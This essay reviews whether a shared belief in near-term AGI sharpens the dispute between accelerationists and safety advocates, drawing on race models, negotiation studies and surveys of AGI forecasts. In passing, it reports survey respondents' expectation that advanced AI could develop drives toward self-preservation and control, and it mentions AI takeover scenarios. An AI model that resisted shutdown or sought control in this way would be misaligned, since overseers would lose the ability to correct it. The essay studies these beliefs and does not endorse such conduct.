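# Belief in imminent AGI and the dispute between accelerationists and safety advocates

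## How a shared deadline could sharpen a dispute

Accelerationists want companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) as fast as possible, while safety advocates give priority to preventing a catastrophe from it. Some observers say that both sides have short timelines, meaning that they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work) within about ten years, and that this shared belief makes their dispute fiercer.

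Two people who expect AGI in fifty years can disagree about its dangers without urgency. Both will see a good deal of evidence before anyone has to act, and neither needs the other's agreement this year. If they expect AGI in three years instead, the same disagreement is harder to set aside. There are several possible reasons for this, and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

A short timeline leaves little time to wait for evidence. Technical disputes often end when somebody runs the experiment or when the feared thing happens on a small scale first. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The two later dates allow eight to eighteen more years of science and philosophy before the dangerous period begins. In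 the 2027 world, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, who wrote the note, expect no binding international agreements and only limited government use of AI. They also think an early arrival probably means a fast takeoff (the stretch between AGI and AI that transforms the physical world), which would give institutions less warning. People who agree on the date may still disagree about takeoff, as the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra stresses. But someone who expects the 2027 world cannot easily suggest waiting to see how the next few models turn out, because those may be the models in dispute.

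The dispute could also sharpen because both sides can point to losses that nobody could undo, whereas the losers of an ordinary political fight can try to repeal the law after the next election. Safety-focused people fear human extinction, or a civilization that hands control to AI systems built around hastily chosen values. Accelerationists can point to the people who would die during a pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book against building superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

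A first-mover advantage makes each side's plan a threat to the other's. *To regulate or not* (2019) models this as a race that takes W rounds at speed 1. Each developer can follow safety procedures, which reduces its payoff and keeps it at speed 1, or skip them and move at a higher speed s, finishing in W/s rounds. If W is 60 and s is 1.5, the careful developer needs 60 rounds and the careless one 40. The careless one also risks a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained. In simulations of such races reported in *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), developers who ignored safety always won when the prize was near. When it was far off, they won only if the risk was low.

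The 2023 text gives AGI as an example of a prize that would probably take very long to reach, and safer-than-human driving as a near one. Anyone who now expects AGI within a few years would count it as a near prize too. That changes the modellers' advice, because they recommend regulation in short races. A careful developer who accepts this has reason to fear a careless rival. A developer who thinks the slower party loses will believe that caution means losing, and people who want the United States to reach AGI before China reason in the same way. The model leaves out one source of anger, because its disasters harm only the developer who skipped the precautions, whereas safety-focused people fear a disaster that harms everyone.

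Moral stakes affect what counts as a decent concession. Meeting halfway is reasonable in a dispute over a road budget, but to someone who believes a policy may well kill everybody, accepting half of it looks like complicity. *Full speed ahead!*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, shows how this can divide people who broadly agree on when AGI will arrive. Häggström writes that humanity has arrived at "crunch time". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expected what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center perhaps as soon as late 2026, perhaps a few years later, and ended an essay on the risks with "We have no time to lose." Häggström nevertheless calls the accelerationism he finds in Amodei's essay and Bostrom's paper "abhorrent".

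Häggström's complaint is about ethics and has little to do with forecasting. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive and recommends immediate launch in some cases even at a 95% risk of catastrophe. Häggström objects that the paper never mentions consent, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. But the date does appear to make the dispute more heated. Häggström recalls writing in a 2016 book that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking an earlier argument of Bostrom's literally, at a time when the discussion seemed abstract. Now the thought of policymakers reading the new paper gives him nightmares. This example is only suggestive, because it is one man's account of his own feelings. Bostrom's argument also changed along with the timeline, from the enormous value of reducing existential risk to a case that mostly favours speed.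 And Häggström still counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, and finds things to admire in both men.

### An illustration with numbers

The following numbers are an illustration and estimate nothing. A government has to decide whether to delay AI development. Let p be the chance that AGI arrives before anyone can revisit the choice, and r the chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed. Count the value of a future without catastrophe as 1. Suppose that delay halves r and costs 3% of the future's value, and that neither effect matters unless AGI does arrive before the choice comes round again. Delay is then worth

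p(r/2 − 0.03)

An accelerationist who puts r at 1% values delay at p(0.005 − 0.03), or −0.025p, and considers it a mistake. A safety advocate who puts r at 20% values it at p(0.10 − 0.03), or +0.07p, and wants it. Their valuations differ by 0.095p.

| Shared p | Value of delay if r = 1% | Value of delay if r = 20% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0025 | +0.007 | 0.0095 |
| 0.8 | −0.020 | +0.056 | 0.076 |

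Between the two rows, both people come to expect AGI sooner but keep their views about risk, and the same disagreement now produces a gap eight times as large. If they had agreed about r, the gap would have been zero at every p, so a shared short timeline multiplies the effect of a disagreement about risk but does not create the disagreement. Some disagreements about risk also don't matter for policy. The break-even point is r = 6%, so two people who put the danger at 10% and 40% both want the delay, whatever the date.

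If r stays at 20% and only the timelines differ, someone with p = 0.8 values delay at 0.056, and someone with p = 0.1 values it at 0.007. Both values are positive, so both people favor delay, though they disagree about how urgent it is.

That last result assumes that delay does no harm until AGI is near. Some losses would come at once, such as cancelled data centers or delayed medical uses of present-day AI. If the whole 3% loss comes at once, delay is worth pr/2 − 0.03. The gap between the two people with a shared p is still 0.095p. At p = 0.1 both oppose delay (−0.0295 and −0.02), but at p = 0.8 the accelerationist still opposes it (−0.026) while the safety-focused person supports it (+0.05). In this version, sharing a short timeline leads them to support opposite policies. Two people who both put r at 20% can also take opposite sides merely because their timelines differ, so whether a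 difference over dates is only about urgency depends on when the losses from delay occur.

People in the field make similar calculations. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), an essay addressed to accelerationists, Logan Riggs reasons that about 1% of the world's people die each year, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by at least one percentage point. By this reasoning, anyone who puts the risk below 1% should reject the delay. Riggs's own estimate is about 10%, and he would judge a proposed slowdown by how much it lowered that figure.

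Bostrom finds a similar reversal using more detailed models. In the simplest, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. Launching at once beats never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. When he lets the launch date vary, a low starting risk generally favours launching immediately and a higher one favours waiting, usually for a single-digit number of years. He also finds that very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an earlier launch, because in the first case a short wait is enough and in the second waiting does little to reduce the risk. So people who agree about both the date and the danger can still disagree about whether a delay would accomplish anything.

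They can disagree about values too. Matthew Barnett, a self-described accelerationist, wrote under Grace's essay that his disputes with others are often about what matters, not just about facts. He asked how bad it would be to delay medical technologies that would otherwise have saved ageing parents. Michael Dickens, another commenter, pointed out that Riggs's one-point threshold holds only for someone who gives no weight to people not yet born. In the illustration, such differences change the loss from delay. If that loss rises from 3% to 15%, even a person who puts r at 20% arrives at −0.05p. A short timeline therefore magnifies disagreements about values as well as disagreements about risk.

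The arithmetic measures how much each person thinks the world loses if the other gets their way, but it is a poor measure of anger. Grace draws the opposite conclusion from high stakes, arguing that they put most people on the same side because nearly everyone gains from a great future and from not being dead. MacAskill and Taylor are a small example of people who disagree about high stakes and still work together. On a scale where 1 would mean that every condition they list for a very good future holds, Taylor scores the future after a 2027 arrival without an AI takeover at 0.21 and MacAskill scores it at 0.044. They published these scores side by side in one table, despite a nearly fivefold difference over something both consider enormously important. The example is limited, though, because co-authors choose each other and nobody's plan depended on whose number was right.

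### What happens to people under time pressure

Nobody appears to have measured whether a shared short timeline makes AI researchers more hostile to one another. The closest evidence comes from experiments on bargaining against a deadline, and on the whole it counts against the idea. Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998), in *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, pooled the existing experiments and found that high time pressure made negotiators more likely to concede, cooperate and reach agreement. The effect on strategy was weaker when the negotiation was complex or the opponent was inflexible. Both conditions largely apply to AI policy, so the average result may not carry over.

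Whether people negotiate for themselves or for others also matters. Mosterd and Rutte (2000), in *Effects of time pressure and accountability to constituents on negotiation*, had people play a bargaining game with the payoffs of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. Time pressure made people playing for themselves less competitive and produced more agreements, but it made those representing constituents more competitive and produced more impasses. Company executives, heads of campaign groups and politicians are all representatives in this sense. Two researchers might therefore soften towards each other in private as the deadline approaches, but harden when they speak for their organisations. This is the best experimental support available for the claim that deadlines inflame disputes, but it is a single laboratory experiment.

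*Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003) reports two psychology studies of whether negotiators under time pressure process information less carefully, rely more on rules of thumb and miss agreements that would benefit both sides. *The Need for Closure*, a summary of research on the University of Maryland's website, lists time pressure among the conditions that make people want a firm answer quickly. Groups whose members strongly want such an answer tend to reject dissenters, favour their own members and think worse of outsiders. The AI dispute at its worst seems similar, but these findings may not apply to it, because time pressure in a laboratory lasts an hour or so and people live with an AGI forecast for years.

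The bargaining evidence is also hard to apply here. In a typical bargaining experiment, both sides concede because both lose if time runs out without a deal. If accelerationists and safety advocates reach no deal, development continues, which is roughly what accelerationists want. So the pressure to concede falls mainly on the people who want delay.

A shared disaster is a better model of the hopeful case, in which a common deadline brings people together. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020), in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, put 246 people into 41 groups of six. Each player began with 40 units of money and could pay 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pot each round. A group that failed to collect 120 units in time faced a 90% chance of losing whatever its members had kept. Players still cooperated when everyone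 knew that the game would end after round ten. More than 65% of these groups reached the target, though only at the last moment, and the others came very close.

Forecasts of AGI offer no such certainty, and Fernández Domingos and colleagues also tested an uncertain deadline. In some sessions the roll of a die could end the game from round eight, in others from round six, while the average length stayed at ten rounds. Under this uncertainty, players contributed earlier. Their contributions also became more unequal, with more people giving well above or well below a fair share, and groups in the most uncertain sessions appeared to succeed less often. Successful groups tended to have members who reciprocated generosity. The "polarization" in the paper's title refers to these unequal contributions, not to hostility. More importantly, every player accepted the same 90% risk. Accelerationists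 and safety advocates mostly disagree about how likely disaster is, so a deadline can hardly unite them against one that half of them do not expect.

### Doubts about urgency, and about cause and effect

Much of the dispute's intensity comes from the inference that, because AGI may come soon, everyone should prioritise the early scenario. MacAskill and Taylor doubt this inference. They set aside how probable each arrival date is and ask where effort would do the most good if that date proved right. An early arrival is more neglected and carries a higher risk of AI takeover, which favours working on it, but a later one allows money, staff and understanding to grow first. They also estimate how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover. Taylor's estimates are 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and MacAskill's are 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Averting a takeover is therefore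 worth 29% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world on her numbers, and 54% more on his. The value of the early world is lowered mainly by extreme concentration of power, and that of the late world by the greater influence of authoritarian governments.

They are not confident in these figures. A slightly different model, or guesses made on another day, could have reversed the order, and they still think that experienced researchers who can start at once should probably work on the short timeline. But there is still a reason for patience, because outreach to students, help for junior politicians and the growth of a safety community in China all take a long time to show results. Someone who gives the later dates some weight has relationships to protect, and so has a reason not to treat each disagreement as the last one that matters.

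A more awkward objection is that the cause may run the other way, and people may expect AGI soon because of where they stand in the dispute. *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025) reports that many researchers regard company leaders' talk of imminent AGI as marketing spin. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of AGI just over the horizon tilts debates about AI in favor of the firms making the promise. An executive who needs investors has a motive to announce an early date and to attack regulation, so the two would appear together even if the date did nothing to cause the attack. Group membership could have the same effect without a financial motive. A young researcher who joins a circle where everyone expects AGI by 2030 may adopt the group's date and its opponents together.

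This objection fits company executives better than it fits people who want development to stop, since those people have no product to sell. It still partly applies to them, because an organisation that warns of a danger attracts more attention and donations when the danger looks close. Either group could have a motive for its belief and still be right.

Sociologists who study technological promises have explained how an expectation can come to bind the people who hold it. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements, with the worldwide race for high-definition television as one of his cases. An engineer says a technology is coming. Funders pay for it, competitors notice the funding and start their own programmes, and soon nobody feels able to stay out. Nerlich (2017) quotes a later article by van Lente and colleagues in which expectations attract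 allies, define roles and build "mutually binding obligations and agendas". Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies this kind of analysis to AGI, which he says has drawn unprecedented investment and political attention despite lacking a clear definition.

If that is right, a company that has promised AGI within a few years has also hired people, borrowed money and signed contracts for computing power based on that date. A critic who proposes a five-year delay is then asking it to break commitments. The resulting fight would be bitter, partly because of the timeline but in large part because of money and obligations. Predicted dates would also be partly self-fulfilling, since money that arrives because people expect AGI soon can bring AGI closer.

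Asking the people closest to AI systems may not settle who is forecasting honestly. MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that confidence in a technology does not simply rise with closeness to it. As sociologists usually draw his curve, the people who build a system know its weak points and have doubts, committed users and managers one step away have the fewest doubts, and hostile outsiders have the most. If AI fits this curve, the firmest timelines would come from executives and investors. But Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found it hard to separate producers from users in practice, and found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting the faults in their own models. AI researchers both build these systems and use them all day, so they would be at least as hard to place on the curve.

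Researchers could test whether forecasts affect how people treat their opponents, or the reverse, by finding people whose forecasts changed while their employer and friends stayed the same, and checking whether their treatment of opponents changed too. If no such cases can be found, the most useful disputes to study are those between people who expected AGI by the same date but had different interests, and those in which one side never believed in the date.

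## When AI researchers expect AGI

Some accelerationists and safety advocates expect AGI within about ten years, and most AI researchers may or may not agree. The evidence about researchers' views is fairly good for 2023 and patchier for 2026. Published dates need careful reading, because a small change in the question researchers are asked can move the answer by decades.

### Surveys up to 2023

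Twenty years ago, few people in the field expected human-level AI soon. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 participants estimated the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and fifty chose "never". Müller and Bostrom (2016) published these figures in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, alongside their own survey from 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and asked respondents by what year it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answers differed somewhat by group.

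| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

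The AGI conference-goers supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median 50% date, 2040, is the same as the overall median. Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised the events where they recruited these respondents, whom they describe as committed to the view that AI research should return to general intelligence. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only the 29 highly cited authors were leading experts. Their median was 2050, only ten years later than the overall one. Individual answers varied widely. The mean 50% date was 2081, with a standard deviation of 153 years, and 28 people thought the chance would never reach 90%.

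The groups differed more over what would follow. On average, the AGI conference-goers gave a 28% chance to an extremely good long-run outcome and 24% to an existential catastrophe. The highly cited authors gave 20% and 8%, and the Greek association's members gave 31% and 6%. The conference-goers, who had the earliest 50% date, also put the most weight on the two extremes combined, at 52%. Averages don't show whether the same individuals put substantial weight on both extremes, but a group like this could easily include people on both sides of a bitter argument.

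The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, for which the group wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences and received 352 replies (21%). Its definition was stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, requiring unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. In a second survey, in 2022, the date was 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a date of 2047 from an October 2023 survey, to which 2,778 researchers replied.

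The expected date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the year after ChatGPT launched. The third survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but authors from the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample, so the broader sample doesn't seem to explain the change.

Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of years and probabilities from each respondent and fitted a smooth curve to them. They then averaged the curves and found that the average reached 50% in 2047. It reached 10% in 2027, four years after the survey. A researcher who agreed with the average would have had a long timeline by the standards of this dispute, but would still have given a 10% chance to the dates that worry people with short timelines.

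The forecasts depended a good deal on how the question was asked. Half the respondents named the years by which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and the other half gave probabilities for given years. The 50% date was 2040 in the first group, 17 years away, and 2057 in the second, 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range of individual answers along with any headline date, and its author has very high confidence in that advice.

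Despite this spread, only 10% of the 671 respondents who compared their own view with that of the typical AI researcher thought they disagreed "a lot" about when high-level machine intelligence would exist.

### Why full automation seemed so much further away

Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation of labor, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast of the 774 respondents reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. In 2022 the gap was 104 years.

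These forecasts are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. The two questions describe nearly the same event, yet respondents expected it within a young researcher's working life when asked about tasks and in the next century when asked about occupations.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answering the question about occupations had just estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind obstacles that the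 word "tasks" does not. Some people may have considered physical work only when they read about jobs. Others may have estimated when employers would replace workers, although the question told them to consider feasibility, not adoption.

That last misreading is easy to make. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, describe the full-automation estimate as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability, which is what the question had ruled out. (Language models did most of the drafting of the review, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it.)

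The 2047 estimate is the earlier of two answers researchers gave to almost the same question, so quoting it as the view of the field leaves out the later answer. Nobody knows which answer better reflects what researchers believed in 2023. In its guide, AI Impacts favours combining the two, though with only moderate confidence.

Relaxing the definition of human-level AI seems to change forecasts less than asking about occupations instead of tasks. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defined human-level AI as able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives the survey's median date as 2060, almost exactly the date AI Impacts got in 2016 and 2022 for AI that could do every task.

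### Experts, laboratory staff and the public in 2026

No survey of AI researchers on that scale appears to have followed. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still called the 2023 survey the most recent large one. The best newer evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members repeatedly answer questions about AI. Its experts include industry leaders, policy researchers and economists as well as AI scientists, so they are not a sample of AI researchers. The panel also includes superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

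Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's latest forecasts of AGI, made between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

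These years assume that AGI arrives this century, so they make it look closer than the panel thinks it is. Multiplying by 80% leaves about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and the overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate answers. The years are also biased in the other direction, because panellists were forecasting when most of them would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects the system itself in 2045 might allow several more years for doubters to be convinced.

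The panel's forecasts have risen modestly. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts who answered both times raised their forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups may be revising their forecasts too slowly. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which meant that most of the progress the experts expected by December had already happened.

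Staff at Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, expect major advances much sooner. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports on surveys of 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Of the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Neither figure is a forecast of AGI, because AI might manage that while still failing at much ordinary office work. The answers about people's own jobs come closer to one. Over half of the staff expected that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they now do at work, but only 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs.

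The comparison is slightly uneven. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains that the public could answer "don't know" and the staff could not. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose that answer, depending on the question, and the analysis left them out. Counting them as people who don't expect a Nobel-level discovery would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When the polling firm repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, the figure was 44%, still far below 91%.

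The staff survey covered every department, so it reflects the views of the company more than those of AI researchers. Its most useful results may be the points on which staff and the public agreed. Both groups had similar views of what AI can already do. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve.

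### Safety researchers, academics and industry

Unlike these surveys, Field's separates safety researchers from everyone else. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience or publications in machine learning, and 111 (10%) replied. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), five of which are especially relevant here.

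| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

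Safety researchers clearly rejected the idea that AGI is too far away to worry about, while the other two groups averaged close to neutral. Across the whole sample, 42% agreed with the idea. However, every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. If their answers varied as much as everyone else's, their average has a standard error of about 0.5, so a gap of 1.3 is probably not due to chance. But most of the safety researchers came through a single Cambridge fellowship programme, to which Field also belonged, and they may not resemble safety researchers elsewhere.

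The statement also combines a prediction of when AGI will arrive with a view about what deserves attention. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 may worry now because safety research is slow, while someone who expects it in 2035 may think there is nothing useful to do yet. The question about existing paradigms is less ambiguous. Safety researchers leaned towards yes on it, and the other two groups leaned towards no.

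For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, and 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Someone who holds this view could still expect a better method soon, but the result gives some reason to doubt confident predictions of AGI in 2027 or 2028.

Field also asked when people thought AGI should be built, with answers ranging from never to as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", and industry professionals were more divided. These answers, which Field calls "desired AGI timelines", are policy preferences rather than forecasts. The safety researchers in this sample thought AGI was close enough to worry about and wanted it later. An engineer could want it as fast as possible and also believe that existing methods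 will never produce it. That engineer would be an accelerationist who expects AGI to take a long time, contrary to the claim that both camps believe it is near.

Field found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to want AGI sooner and to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can simply switch off a system that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, they put safety research first, and they know the theoretical safety literature better. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, and those who would never build AGI rated it 1.8.

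The clusters differ mostly over what AI will be like. Field reports that the statement about AGI being too far away also correlates with other beliefs, but is not among the five statements with the strongest correlations. This is weak evidence that timing is not the main source of disagreement, a point that a 2023 adversarial collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters tested more directly. There was also little sign of hostility, as industry respondents rejected the claim that safety work wastes time at least as firmly as safety researchers did. Much of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity, since 63% of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

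### Forecasters who changed their dates

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the predictions of forecasters who have published at least two precise dates for AGI. Following the same people avoids a problem with surveys that draw new respondents each time, where the average can move without anyone changing their mind. The forecasters include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Ajeya Cotra, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on the scenario *AI 2027*. The chart defines AGI as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting tools, concedes that this definition fits some of the forecasters' predictions only loosely.

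Between 2023 and early 2025, most of them moved their expected dates for AGI earlier, with Tamay Besiroglu among the exceptions. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved their dates later, and the combined forecast on the prediction site Metaculus also moved later. Only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who published a revision moved their date earlier. FutureSearch attributes the change in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates to rapid progress at Anthropic.

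Company leaders' predictions since then have been at the early end. In May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested that AI might be able to develop its own successors by the end of 2028, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026). In October The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported that Hassabis expects AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. On November 25 his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts are not directly comparable, because "minimal" implies a lower bar than Hassabis's definition.

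The reversals count against the suspicion that people adopt whatever date suits their employer or their friends. Amodei needed investors in 2025 as much as he had in 2024, and his date moved later anyway. A motive that always favours early dates can't explain why a date would move later and then back. It could still explain why a person's dates are early on the whole. Forecasters who read one another's work may also shift together for social reasons. The chart covers only people who care enough about AGI to keep publishing dates for it, which leaves out most AI researchers.

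### Who joins the companies, and who answers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path from present systems to AI that automates AI research. Academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas would overcome. The sample was not random, and most of the 182 people invited did not take part, but the interviewees' explanations for the divide are useful.

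One explanation is recruitment. Interviewees at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them, which could make short timelines common there even if working at a company changed nobody's mind. Another is experience. One former company researcher recalled seeing argument after argument against rapid progress turn out to be false. More sceptical interviewees said that companies have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Academics also face pressure. A PhD student said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

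Outsiders should give extra weight to laboratory staff's predictions if experience explains the gap, but not if recruitment or money does. Forecasts from the same people before and after they joined a company would help settle which explanation is right, but nobody appears to have collected them. Fear of ridicule should affect answers to an anonymous survey less than remarks in a seminar, which is a reason to prefer the figures from Grace and colleagues to impressions of what academics say in public.

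Impressions of whole countries may be equally unreliable. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there don't believe an intelligence explosion is possible. Yet in the 2023 survey, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Both can be true, since a person may expect human-level AI without expecting it to improve itself explosively.

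Survey results can also be biased by who chooses not to respond. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of the AGI conference-goers replied but only 10% of the Greek association's members did, so the pooled date leaned towards the enthusiasts' views. About 85% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 did not answer. Researchers might ignore an invitation because they find talk of AGI silly or because they are too busy building it. Grace and colleagues tried to limit the problem by describing the survey only vaguely and offering $50, and where they checked, they found no bias large enough to change the results much. Field's survey leaves more room for doubt because its sample was small and its response rate was 10%.

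People in AI safety circles have expectations closer to those of the laboratories. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) summarises predictions from 421 people who answered an online survey between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional with views fairly common in the AI safety community. The respondents' median forecasts for 2025 benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate, which counts in their favour, although accuracy over one year is weak evidence about 2030.

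Short timelines therefore seem to be concentrated in the laboratories and in safety circles. They were not typical of AI researchers in 2023 or of the wider group of experts in the spring of 2026. Even within the same organisation, Sarma and colleagues note, people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. The evidence about ordinary researchers is also three years old. Their 50% date moved by thirteen years between the last two surveys, and a new survey might find that it has moved as far again. Until then, the claim that both camps believe AGI is near should be limited to company leaders, their staff and the people who organise against them. A large part of the field belongs to neither camp and, when last surveyed, expected AGI to take decades.

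## An eight-week study of why forecasters disagree about AI risk

Surveys can show that people who fear AI tend to expect it sooner, but not how much disagreement would remain if everyone agreed on the date. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied the disagreement more directly. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would destroy humanity, had them argue for eight weeks, and asked them to work out what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024.

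The study followed the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity between June and October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk, and others that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. If either suspicion was right, more time together should have brought the groups closer together.

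### How the study worked

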